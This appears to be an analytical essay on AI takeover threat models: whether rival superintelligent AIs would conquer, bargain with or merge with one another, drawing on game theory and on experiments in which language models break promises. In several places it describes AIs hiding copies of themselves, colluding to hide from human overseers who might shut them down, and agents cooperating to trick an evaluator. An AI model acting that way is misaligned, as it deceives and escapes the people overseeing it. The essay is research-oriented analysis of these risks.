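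The two philosophers think several AIs would be safer for people than one, so they look for ways to make conquest harder. One is to limit the resources available to every AI. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the laggard is 51 days behind. The laggard needs 101 days to defend itself, so the leader wins by a day. If scarcer resources make attacks and defences take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the lag plus the defence takes 126, so the laggard survives.

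The draft discusses the remaining assumptions only briefly. If the laggard can see that the leader has planned an attack, the leader can no longer hope to catch it undefended. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein appeal to the commitment problem to defend the assumption that AIs won't bargain. Goldstein (2025, *AI and Society*) later applied a bargaining model of war to conflicts between AI and humanity.

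### Allies, hidden copies and absorbed rivals

Allies could make an attack take longer or a defence take less time. A rival that has already fixed a flaw can send the fix to the others, so that they don't each have to find it. Allies can also threaten joint retaliation, which would make a failed attack worse for the attacker. Having allies helps most if victory depends on relative strength. A leader with 40% of the world's computing power is twice as strong as each of three rivals with 20%, but weaker than all three together. The three rivals still need to notice the danger and agree to act before the leader strikes.

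A rival AI could hide copies of itself faster than it could secure every computer it uses. The leader's attack would then take longer, because it would have to find all the copies. Wu (2022) adds in a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, that a leader may not know some of its rivals exist, because they are developing in secret. But a copy that survives on a few stolen computers may be unable to challenge the winner, in which case the world has two agents but only one top-level power.

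Absorbing a rival also counts as conquest in the model, provided the rival permanently loses its power. Taking over the rival's computers would give the winner more resources than destroying them, but would probably take longer. Wu points out that a lead large enough to break into a rival's systems must also last long enough to bring them fully under control, and the rival may find a way to resist in the meantime. An absorbed AI that keeps its old goals still counts as a separate agent.

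### The case that no AI gets far enough ahead

In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge leans towards a future with several AIs of roughly equal power. His main reason is that self-improvement may be too slow to turn a small lead into a large one. A small lead would grow large only if the leading AI's abilities doubled in much less time than its nearest rival needed to catch up. If training a successor takes three to six months, as Millidge thought usual in January 2026, an AI with a three-month lead can train at most one successor before its rival starts training its own.

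He also suspects that each round will bring smaller gains. Each further drop in a model's error rate requires a large increase in training resources. Progress in algorithms has been roughly steady even though the people and money devoted to it have grown quickly. More chips and electricity take months or years to obtain, however clever the AI is.

Millidge concedes that an AI might, like people, learn new methods without a full retraining, or might improve the software around its core model much faster than the model itself. Either would shorten the cycle. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure other countries about its AI programme, treats it as possible that a small early lead would grow into a much larger one.

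An AI may not need a growing lead to conquer its rivals. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a leader that stays one month ahead wins if its attack takes less than a month. Slow self-improvement protects the trailing AI only if an attack needs a large gap in ability, as Millidge assumes, or if a larger gap would shorten the attack.

Millidge also examines how a leader might attack, and cyberattacks look fastest to him. A leader that got into a rival's computers could delete the rival's AI or quietly corrupt its training. He thinks computer security generally favours defenders, but suspects that a fully self-improved superintelligence would be very good at breaking in. He guesses that a biological attack on a rival's staff could take weeks to months to prepare. Gaining political power or enough money to buy up the world's computers would probably take longer than a lead of a few months. His conclusion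 that a leader will run out of time therefore depends mostly on cyber defences withstanding an attacker unlike any they have faced.

His last reason is that rivals will combine against the strongest. In strategy games such as Civilization, a human playing against the computer often builds an empire that nobody can stop. In games between people, weaker players see this coming and form alliances, and often two evenly matched blocs remain. Millidge expects AIs to do the same, and he thinks such a balance could last indefinitely.

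The comparison is limited because players usually know roughly how strong their opponents are and can talk to one another instantly, whereas an AI may be able to hide its strength until it attacks. Millidge notes that history has followed this pattern less closely than the games do, because communication was slow and states wanted things other than relative power. Like Bostrom, he expects AIs to be largely free of the internal rivalries that hold back large human organisations, which would help a leader to keep growing.

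*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) answers a similar, already familiar argument that many projects would advance together and coalitions would offset any leader's advantage. It uses historical analogies to argue that one side could take over even if AI progressed gradually, at 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution. A few months later, Kokotajlo concluded that one of his key arguments was flawed and replaced it with an improved version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Gradual progress doesn't rule out conquest, but historical analogies alone don't show that conquest is likely.

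### Conquest after years of balance

In the simple model, a finished defence stops all later attacks, so a laggard that survives the first attack is permanently safe. If new weapons can defeat old defences, the laggard could still be conquered later, for example after the second technological breakthrough that Bostrom describes. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) also allows for a singleton to emerge from a world of many powers if the balance between them changes.

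However long two AIs have coexisted, the inequality still holds if time is counted from the new discovery. Suppose A and B have coexisted for ten years, each with defences the other can't break. A then discovers a method that would defeat B's defences, and needs 40 days to turn it into a working attack. If B makes or steals the same discovery after 25 days and needs 10 more to protect itself, it is safe on day 35. If B learns of it only on day 35, its protection is ready on day 45, five days after A attacks.

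Wu argues that attempts at late conquest will often fail because turning a discovery into power takes time. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945, and even then the United States did not gain control of the world. During such a delay, rivals can draw on the same scientific knowledge, and they need only find a way to resist, which is usually easier than finding a way to dominate. But AIs might go from discovery to weapon much faster than the physicists of the 1940s, and even an easier defence takes time to build. Wu also acknowledges that Europeans used ships and guns to conquer peoples who didn't have them.

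Late conquest may not even need a discovery. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest two formulas for replacing certain victory with a probability that depends on C1 and C2, the computing power that the leader and the laggard spend on conflict. One formula depends on the ratio between them:

C1^m / (C1^m + C2^m)

The other depends on the difference:

1 / (1 + e^(k(C2 − C1)))

The constants m and k determine how much an advantage matters. Suppose the leader spends 60 units and its rival 40. With m = 1 and k = 0.02, both formulas give the leader about a 60% chance of winning. If both sides' spending grows tenfold, to 600 and 400, the ratio formula still gives 60%, but the difference formula gives 98%. Under the difference formula, growth could end a balance that had made war too risky for years, even if the ratio of spending stayed the same. Nobody knows which formula would better fit a war between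 AIs.

Millidge describes a late victory in which the losing AIs survive. An AI that grew strong enough to stop its rivals from launching self-copying spacecraft could claim most of the universe while they kept their territory on Earth. It would have to keep blocking their launches for thousands or even millions of years, until its own distant colonies were too well established to dislodge. The number of agents would not change, but one of them would control almost all the resources.

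A power that is falling behind has reason to attack before the balance shifts further, so the side that makes a discovery may not be the one that survives. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that writers since Thucydides, the ancient Greek historian, have seen uneven growth as a cause of war. It also describes how an AI-driven technological revolution could make states fear that rivals will overtake them.

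## Agreements between rival AIs and what makes them hold

An AI that expects to win a war would do better to get the same gains without fighting. Both sides lose something by fighting, so both would gain by agreeing in advance to whatever settlement the fighting would have produced. The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treated their failure to do so as the central puzzle about war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein avoid this puzzle in their model of AI conquest by assuming that the AIs cannot strike a bargain. Whether that assumption is safe depends on what stops rational rivals from bargaining, and on whether AIs could build something that makes a bargain hold.

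### Deals that beat war

Suppose two AIs, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.9, and each side loses 5 in the war. Fighting is worth 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85 to A and 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5 to B. Both do better under any division that gives A between 85 and 95 and B the rest, such as 90 for A and 10 for B.

In general, let p be A's chance of winning, and let cA and cB be the two sides' costs of war as fractions of the prize. Both sides then prefer any division that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB to war. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width is the combined cost of war, so it shrinks as war does less damage or the prize grows. Two AIs fighting over the whole of the future, each able to restore its losses from backups, might each put the cost of war at only 1% of the prize. If A had a 90% chance of winning, the range would run from 89% to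 91%. They could still reach a deal that both prefer to war, but they would have much less room for error.

If two AIs like taking risks, there might be no deal that both prefer to war. Fearon assumes that each side values a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all of it. He doubts that many leaders have felt otherwise, though Hitler may have. An AI might feel otherwise if it saw a small part of the universe as barely better than nothing. Suppose the value of a share to each AI is proportional to the square of its size, so that half the prize is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. A then needs a share of about 92 to give up the war and B needs about 22, which add up to more than 100.

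### Why bargains fail

Fearon argues that even when there are deals both sides would prefer to fighting, rational powers can fail to reach one because they hide what they know, cannot divide what they are competing for, or cannot trust each other to keep the terms.

Hidden information can make both sides too optimistic. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.9 and B puts its own at 0.3, A holds out for 85 and B for 25. Sharing what they know would correct this, but each side gets better terms by seeming stronger than it is, so neither can take the other's word. Before their war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. Russia had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan would have been less likely to work. An AI that had found a flaw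 in a rival's servers would face the same problem, because demonstrating the flaw would let the rival fix it.

Rivals may fight because a prize is hard to divide, such as sole command of a weapons network. Fearon finds this the least convincing of his explanations for war, since rivals can usually compensate each other in some other way or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. A and B could roll a ten-sided die and give A the whole prize on nine of the faces. The roll would be worth 90 to A and 10 to B on average, compared with 85 and 5 for war.

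If A loses the roll, it attacks anyway, because war is still worth 85 to it and giving up is worth nothing. The die is therefore worth 98.5 to A and only 0.5 to B, whose chance of defeat has risen from 90% to 99%. B would do better to fight at the start. A could offer B a payment to make up for the risk, but it could take the payment back after conquering B. Powell (2006) argues more generally that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem and not a separate cause of war.

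Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to walk away. People often solve such problems by dealing with each other repeatedly and punishing anyone who cheats, but a gunslinger killed in an ambush can't punish the killer.

A first-strike advantage makes this worse. Suppose A wins with probability 0.97 if it strikes first but only 0.83 if B does. A now needs at least 92 to keep the peace and B needs at least 12, so no division satisfies both, even though both would prefer many divisions to a war in which neither gained an advantage by striking first. Fearon doubts that this has often been enough to cause a war. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first, but they had been at peace with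 the same weapons until then. AIs with newly invented weapons would have no such record to reassure them. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, an attack on a rival with no finished defence always succeeds, which is about as large a first-strike advantage as there could be.

Fearon thinks that wars to prevent a rival's rise are more common. Suppose A and B are evenly matched today, the prize yields 10 a year for ten years, and each side loses 5 by fighting. A is about to receive new chips that will raise its chance of winning to 0.9 from next year. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45 to B. If B waits, it can get at most 10 this year. Next year the remaining prize will be 90, and fighting for it will be worth 0.9 × 90 − 5 = 76 to A, so A will leave B at most 14. Waiting is therefore worth at most 24 to B, so B attacks. A would promise B half of each year's 10, since both would then get 50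 instead of 45, but A would gain by breaking the promise once the chips arrived.

AI abilities may change faster than the strength of states ever has, so this problem could be more severe among AIs. An AI can also keep copies of itself on computers that nobody knows about, which makes it harder to punish than a person or a government. But AIs might be able to read each other's code, and two AIs could design a machine to enforce their agreement. These are the main reasons to think that AIs could make deals that people cannot.

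### Mutual dependence

A deal can hold without any special mechanism if breaking it would do enough harm to the side that breaks it. Suppose A makes the chips that B's datacentres need, and B runs the power grid that supplies A's factories, so that a war would do 30 units of damage to each of them instead of 5. Fighting is then worth 60 to A and a negative amount to B, so both do better with any division that gives A more than 60 than with a war. Even with the first-strike advantage from the earlier example, A will keep the peace if it gets 67, and B will keep it even if it gets nothing.

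The weakness of this arrangement is that each side gains by needing the other less. B can stockpile chips, and A can build its own power stations. The side that becomes independent first can then attack without losing supplies it needs. Knowledge is an especially poor guarantee, because an AI cannot take back a technique it has taught its partner. The October coalition in the AI Futures Project's later scenario has this weakness, since Deep-1 needs Agent-4 only until Deep-1 has caught up.

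### Reading each other's code

The usual example of a deal that fails because the parties don't trust each other is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses a version in which each player gets a payoff of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players both defect and get 1 each.

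The result changes if each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs, one per player, in which no player can do better by switching to a different program. One of his examples, now known as CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. If one player submits anything else, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) summarises a general result that Tennenholtz also proved, that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

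CliqueBot is fragile because it recognises only exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two players who write the same strategy in different programming languages will defect against each other. DupocBot, whose name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is more flexible. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

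Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if their search limit is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Roughly, if a system can prove that "a proof of X would make X true", then it can prove X. Let X be the statement that both copies cooperate. If a short enough proof of X existed, both copies would find it and cooperate, which would make X true. Since this can itself be proved, the theorem implies that a proof of X exists, and the copies find it and cooperate.

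DupocBot cooperates only if it finds proof that the other program will cooperate, while CupodBot cooperates unless it finds proof that the other program will defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the two meet, CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects, whatever the search limit.

These results assume that each program sees exactly what it faces. According to a theorem in the same paper, reading code adds nothing if each player can make its program do anything in the actual game without changing what the other player observes. The only stable outcomes are then those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means that both players defect. A real AI could be in this position if it showed its rival one program and ran another, or behaved well only when it recognised a test. Inspection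 therefore has to cover the chips and datacentres as well as the code.

Current AI systems are large neural networks, and it may be impossible to prove anything about what such a network will do. A rival could instead run a copy of the network and watch its behavior. Another program, εGroundedFairBot, uses this idea. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without checking its opponent. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and cooperates only if the simulated opponent does. The small chance of cooperating without checking stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. But an AI would have to give its rival a working copy of itself, which the rival could search for weaknesses.

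### An enforcer

The gunslingers in Fearon's story have no sheriff, but two AIs could build an enforcer, like the machine M that polices a treaty between A and B, or the treaty-bound superintelligence that *AI 2027* describes. One reader of the AI Futures Project's later scenario described property in space this way, with an AI owning its share of the resources in the sense that the enforcer would stop it from using more.

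A division close to what war would produce is much easier to enforce than a lottery. If A and B have split the prize 90 to 10, A gains by attacking only if its chance of winning is above 95%. Its present chance is 90%, so the enforcer only has to keep that chance from growing. If A and B had held a lottery instead and A had lost, A would gain by attacking whenever its chance of winning was above 5%. The enforcer would then have to be strong enough to cut A's chance from 90% to 5% or less.

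Whoever controls an enforcer this powerful controls both parties, so the AIs must agree on its design and check that nobody has tampered with it. They also have to get through the period before it is strong enough to stop either of them from attacking.

### Replacement in stages

*AI 2027* includes a proposal for how two rival sides could replace their old AIs with one they designed jointly. Both sides install the new AI step by step while monitoring each other's progress. If one side defects when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, as well as all of its opponent's infrastructure.

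Suppose two rival AIs with 100 units of computing power each agree to hand their machines over to a new AI in stages. If one side breaks the agreement when 30% of the machines have been handed over, it has 70 units against the 130 held by its rival and the new AI. At 50%, it has 50 against 150. Secret cheating also becomes riskier with each stage. Either side could hide a datacentre that still runs its old AI, but once most of its own machines run the new one, those machines are bound to find and expose it. According to *AI 2027*, this removes the need for trust or goodwill on either side. During the changeover the world has three agents, the two old AIs and the new one.

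The proposal protects the parties least at the beginning. When 5% of the machines have been replaced, a defector still has 95 units against 105, so its chance of winning is nearly the same as before. The proposal also works less well between unequal rivals. If A has 75 units and B has 25, A still outmatches B and the new AI combined when it has replaced 30% of its machines, with 52.5 units against 47.5, and keeps that advantage until it has replaced a third. B could ask A to go first and replace machines until the two were level, but A would agree only if it was sure that the new AI did not secretly serve B.

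Counting units also assumes they are interchangeable. A side that planned to defect would put the new AI in its least important datacentres first and keep the old one in charge of weapons and communications. The new AI must also really be loyal to the treaty. *AI 2027* concedes that nobody can build such an AI today, but expects it to be easy once developers know how to give a superintelligence the goals they intend. An AI that can learn to follow its developers' specification can learn to follow a treaty instead.

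### Objections to the deal in AI 2027

Gatlen's doubts in *AI 2027 Response* (2025) are mainly about whether Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 could carry out a deal, and less about whether they would want one. Gatlen estimates a 69.9% chance that DeepCent-2 has enough influence over Agent-5 to make a deal worthwhile, if negotiating took no resources. Like all the probabilities in the post, this one is based on intuition.

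The most serious objection is that DeepCent-2 cannot tell whether the successor it designs with Agent-5 is honest, because Agent-5 is much more capable. Gatlen compares this to the used-car market, where buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay less for any car, and some good sales fall through. Similarly, DeepCent-2 might demand a larger share to make up for the risk of fraud, and Agent-5 might refuse.

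B needs a way to check the successor's design, and a larger promised share can't substitute for one. In the earlier example, B can expect only 5 from war, and A would offer up to 15 to avoid one, so B seems to have reason to tolerate a lot of risk. If B thought there was a 50% chance that the successor would give it nothing, a promised share of 15 would still be worth 7.5. The deal becomes worse than war for B only if it thinks the chance of fraud is above two-thirds. But if A can rig the design without B noticing, it gains by doing so whatever it has promised, and B should expect that.

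A second difficulty is that a neural network's goals are spread through the network and mixed in with everything else it has learned. Gatlen estimates a 90.1% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract its own values and transplant them with over 99% accuracy. This matters most for a successor meant to carry on both AIs' goals. An enforcer needs to know only the terms of the treaty, so it might avoid much of the problem, but the parties would still have to write terms that covered what they cared about.

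Gatlen also argues that designing, checking and agreeing on a successor would take time, during which human overseers might grow suspicious or another developer might build a stronger AI. In *AI 2027*, the AIs think so fast that the Agent-5 collective lives through a century in the first half of 2028. That leaves plenty of time for design work, but building chips and inspecting datacentres still happen at ordinary speed, as does the progress of rival developers.

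As an alternative, Gatlen suggests a lottery in which the loser is deleted. Suppose open conflict had a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control and a 10% chance of leaving DeepCent-2 in control. The two could instead agree to a lottery with a 20% chance of deleting Agent-5 and an 80% chance of deleting DeepCent-2. Each would double its chance of survival, and their relative chances would stay at four to one. Any lottery that gave Agent-5 between a 40% and a 90% chance of survival would be better than conflict for both. The winner would be an AI that already exists, so nobody would have to extract or combine the AIs' values.

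Gatlen points out that someone still has to ensure the loser is deleted, without giving either side the means to destroy the other beforehand, and that no stronger third party exists to do it. The loser of the draw has reason to fight, since fighting gives it some chance of survival and deletion gives it none. If both AIs would fight after losing, the odds go back to 50, 40 and 10. If only Agent-5 would fight after losing, DeepCent-2 does even worse.

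| Arrangement | Agent-5 in control | DeepCent-2 in control | Both destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open conflict | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Lottery that both obey | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Lottery that only DeepCent-2 obeys | 88% | 2% | 10% |

The lottery avoids the difficulty of extracting values but needs a powerful enforcer. If two AIs could build an enforcer they both trusted, they would have little need for a lottery, because it could also hold them to an agreed division of the prize.

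### Experiments on today's models

Researchers have begun to test whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make and keep agreements. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four games in which cooperation is best for the group but each player gains by defecting. With nothing added to encourage cooperation, every model, large or small, defected throughout. The researchers then added one of four mechanisms. Players could meet the same partner repeatedly, see a new partner's record, hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan, or sign contracts that attached payments to particular actions.

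Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation. Repeated play was much less effective when partners varied. When the researchers simulated a population in which the most successful models spread, cooperation under the mechanisms rose. In most cases the models justified their choices at least partly by self-interest, so they didn't need to be kind to cooperate. But no player could refuse a payment it owed or overrule the mediator after delegating to it. The experiment shows that models will use reliable enforcement when it is available, but not whether they could build it themselves.

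Without enforcement, models often break promises. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, assigned nine models a publicly announced action in six games, then let them choose their actual action privately. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, and in most of those their written reasoning showed no awareness that they were breaking a promise. Because the researchers assigned the announcements, this is weak evidence about promises that an AI chooses to make.

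In a companion experiment, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the models choose what to promise. Five agents played together for ten rounds, and in each round every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. How often they broke their announcements depended heavily on the game.

| Model | A game with few broken announcements | A game with many |
|---|---|---|
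| GPT-5.2 | Weakest Link, 15.3% | Diner's Dilemma, 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Weakest Link, 0% | Volunteer's Dilemma, 61.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Tragedy of the Commons, 10.2% | El Farol Bar, 98.6% |

In Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so an agent has little to gain by promising more effort than it gives. In the Diner's Dilemma, the group splits a restaurant bill equally, so each agent is tempted to order the expensive dish. In the settings where agents broke their promises most often, over 90% of the broken promises matched a private plan to break them.

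Agents that broke their announcements sometimes helped the group rather than betraying it. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left all five better off than the selfish outcome would have. Some groups also became more honest with experience. Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round of that game but only 6% in the second. But when the researchers mixed models in one group, some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as empty talk. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Rival AIs from different developers may therefore misunderstand each other even when neither plans to cheat.

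Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether models can do the kind of code inspection that Tennenholtz described. They showed models 239 programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would always cooperate with a cooperator for ten rounds. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names and comments, and 84.2% when they scrambled every name in the code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

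The researchers then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, and revise them over ten rounds after reading the opponent's last version. They told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceivers took moderate advantage of the honest agents. When the researchers simulated which types would spread, both honest and deceptive populations were stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but the plain score-maximisers displaced both in a more complicated game about collecting coins. Reading each other's code therefore didn't guarantee that cooperative programs would win. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used models from 2025, and later ones may well read and write such programs better.

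All of these agents were playing for points, and none could eliminate an opponent for good, so the games leave out the feature that makes the gunslingers' problem so hard. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) comes closer, since its agents negotiate during a game of conquest but cannot make binding agreements. According to the paper, there has been little research on how language models use talk over long periods to pursue their own goals.

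There is also some evidence that AI agents cooperate without an agreement. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. An agent that ends its own run can't receive anything in return, so this doesn't look like a bargain. If the agents shared one goal and cared little about their individual survival, they were closer to a single agent than to a coalition.

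### When a coalition breaks up

A coalition is in danger when one member can expect more from fighting than from its share. Suppose that AIs A and B are hiding from people who could shut both down if they saw a fight. This risk raises the damage each AI expects from war from 5 to 20, and the two settle on 80 for A and 20 for B, which beats war for both. Once people can no longer intervene, the expected damage falls back to 5, and war is worth 85 to A, more than its share of 80. The agreement no longer holds after the takeover, although neither AI's strength or goals have changed.

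A and B can renegotiate at that point instead of fighting, and B should accept as little as 5. A coalition can survive large changes in strength if both sides see them coming and can adjust the terms as they happen. It is more likely to break up if the change is hidden, or if one member will soon be strong enough to ignore any terms it accepts now. In the second case the weaker member has to act early, like B before A's new chips arrive.

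Cooperation is also harder when the partners know it will end. As Tewolde and colleagues note, rational players cooperate over repeated games only if they don't know which round is the last. In a known last round nobody can punish a cheat, so everybody cheats. Players foresee this and cheat in the round before as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Two AIs that cooperate to take over the world face a similar problem, because they know that the partnership will matter less once they have succeeded. Each has reason to prepare while they are still working together, for example by hiding copies of itself or keeping discoveries secret, and to suspect the other of doing the same.

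## Combining the goals of several AIs in one successor

Two AIs that suspect each other of preparing for the end of their partnership could merge by shutting down and leaving everything to one successor, so that neither remains to cheat the other. They still need a way to enforce the handover, but only once, whereas partners in a coalition have to watch each other for as long as the coalition lasts. They also have to agree on the successor's goals. The usual proposal is for it to give each AI's goals a fixed weight and maximise the total. That works if the two AIs agree about the facts. If they disagree, both can expect to do better with a successor whose priorities change as it learns.

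### From trading to merging

The proposal goes back at least to *trade or merge?*, a message the computer engineer Wei Dai sent to the SL4 mailing list in July 2008. It compared two ways for AIs to cooperate. They can trade, as companies do, but then they have to bargain over each deal and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side hides what it knows. Or they can merge, by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions and then handing over all their information and property to it. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. An agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers, and the sizes of the gaps between them determine which gambles it will take.

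Merged companies still lose money to managers who serve themselves, but Dai expected merged AIs to avoid this problem. While the successor is being built, each of the original AIs only needs to check that the successor will pursue the agreed goals. Dai thought this was much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

If that is right, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton. AIs that couldn't build a joint successor could rewrite themselves to share one combined utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that everyone had done so. Dai noticed that this process might stop at two groups, because no third party would be left to check them. The final number of agents could depend on how they merge.

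In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai considered what it would mean for people if AIs could merge easily. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Dai replied that AIs able to combine their utility functions would not need laws to keep the peace with each other, so preserving today's legal institutions in the hope that AIs will depend on them would probably be futile.

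### A weighted sum of goals

The weighted average comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem uses Pareto-optimal policies, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for another. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) summarises Harsanyi's result: if every individual and the planner acting for them maximise expected utility, and the planner respects their unanimous preferences, the planner must add up their utilities.

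For two AIs that share the same beliefs, a successor's policy is Pareto-optimal if it maximises

wA × E[UA] + wB × E[UB]

for some positive weights wA and wB that add up to one and never change. UA and UB are the two utility functions, and E[ ] is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes with likelier outcomes counting for more.

Plotting each available policy as a point, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other, shows why. The successor can choose randomly between any two policies, with any odds, so every point on the line between them is also available and the set of points is convex. Each point on the set's upper-right edge is the furthest in some direction, which means it maximises a weighted sum of the two utilities, with weights set by that direction. If the successor's policy doesn't maximise any such sum, it lies inside the edge, and some other policy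 would be better for both AIs.

Suppose A wants factories, B wants telescopes, and the successor has 100 units of resources. If each AI's utility is the square root of the units spent on its goal, equal weights split the resources evenly, and a weight of 0.75 for A splits them 90 to 10 in A's favor. If utility is proportional to the units spent, any weight above 0.5 for A gives A everything. At exactly 0.5, the successor is indifferent between all divisions, so the weights alone don't ensure that both goals get resources.

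In an early version of his work on AIs that serve several parties, Critch suggested adjusting the utility functions very slightly so that the edge of the set curves and each pair of weights picks out one point. The parties could also agree on odds and have the successor draw its weights at random once. If the draw happens after the handover, the loser has already given up its weapons, so it can't go to war over the result as it could in the lottery Gatlen proposed.

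### Bargaining over the weights

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that a policy that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal, though no two nations would agree to it. The weights have to come from bargaining, and the outcome depends on what each side can expect if the talks fail.

Economists call that fallback the disagreement point. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) describes two prominent rules for choosing a deal once the disagreement point is known, the Nash solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

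Suppose A and B would stay in an armed standoff without a merger, with A spending 64 of the 100 units on factories, B spending 4 on telescopes, and the other 32 going on weapons. With square-root utilities, these fallbacks are worth 8 to A and 2 to B. Both rules then give A about 82 units and B about 18, so the successor's weight for A is about 0.68. If A were stronger, with a fallback of 81 units to B's 1, the Nash solution would give A about 92 units and a weight of 0.77.

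The successor's goals therefore permanently reflect the balance of power at the time of the merger. This gives an AI that expects to fall behind reason to merge early, while a growing AI has reason to wait unless its rival offers terms that already reflect that growth.

Critch warns that a party may exaggerate its fallback so that the other concedes it a higher weight in the successor's goals. Inspecting its code would expose a simple lie, but an AI could make the lie true. If it expected better terms by being furious at anything less than 90 units, it could rewrite itself to react that way, and inspection would then confirm the claim. Rivals could guard against this by basing the weights on records of how each AI was trained, before it had any reason to pretend. But an AI that can predict its rival's goals from training records may face a rival just as good at hiding them.

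### When the AIs disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's formula assumes that the parties hold the same beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) drops that assumption. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. They know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

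Suppose a robot must divide a cake between Alice, who is 90% sure the cake is red, and Bob, who is 90% sure it is green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, both get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Both prefer this second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

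No robot with fixed weights can carry out that policy. Let r be Alice's weight and 1 − r Bob's. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and cutting it in half scores 20 for any r. The robot will give Alice the whole cake only if r is at least 2/3, and will give it to Bob only if r is at most 1/3. The colour affects nobody's utility, so seeing it doesn't change these scores, and no r meets both conditions. Choosing between tied options according to the colour doesn't help either. At r = 1/3, for example, half each ties with giving Bob everything, so Alice gets 20 at most.

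Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy must instead maximise

wA × PA × EA[UA] + wB × PB × EB[UB]

at each step. PA is the probability that A's beliefs gave in advance to everything the successor has observed so far, given the actions it took. EA is the expected value according to A's beliefs, updated on those observations. PB and EB are the same for B. The successor judges how well an action serves each party by that party's own view of the world, and it gives more weight to whichever party predicted the observations better.

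If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. The weights become 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling so that they add up to one. A green cake reverses them.

| Robot's choice | Weighted total if the cake is red | Weighted total if the cake is green |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Alice | 27 | 3 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 |
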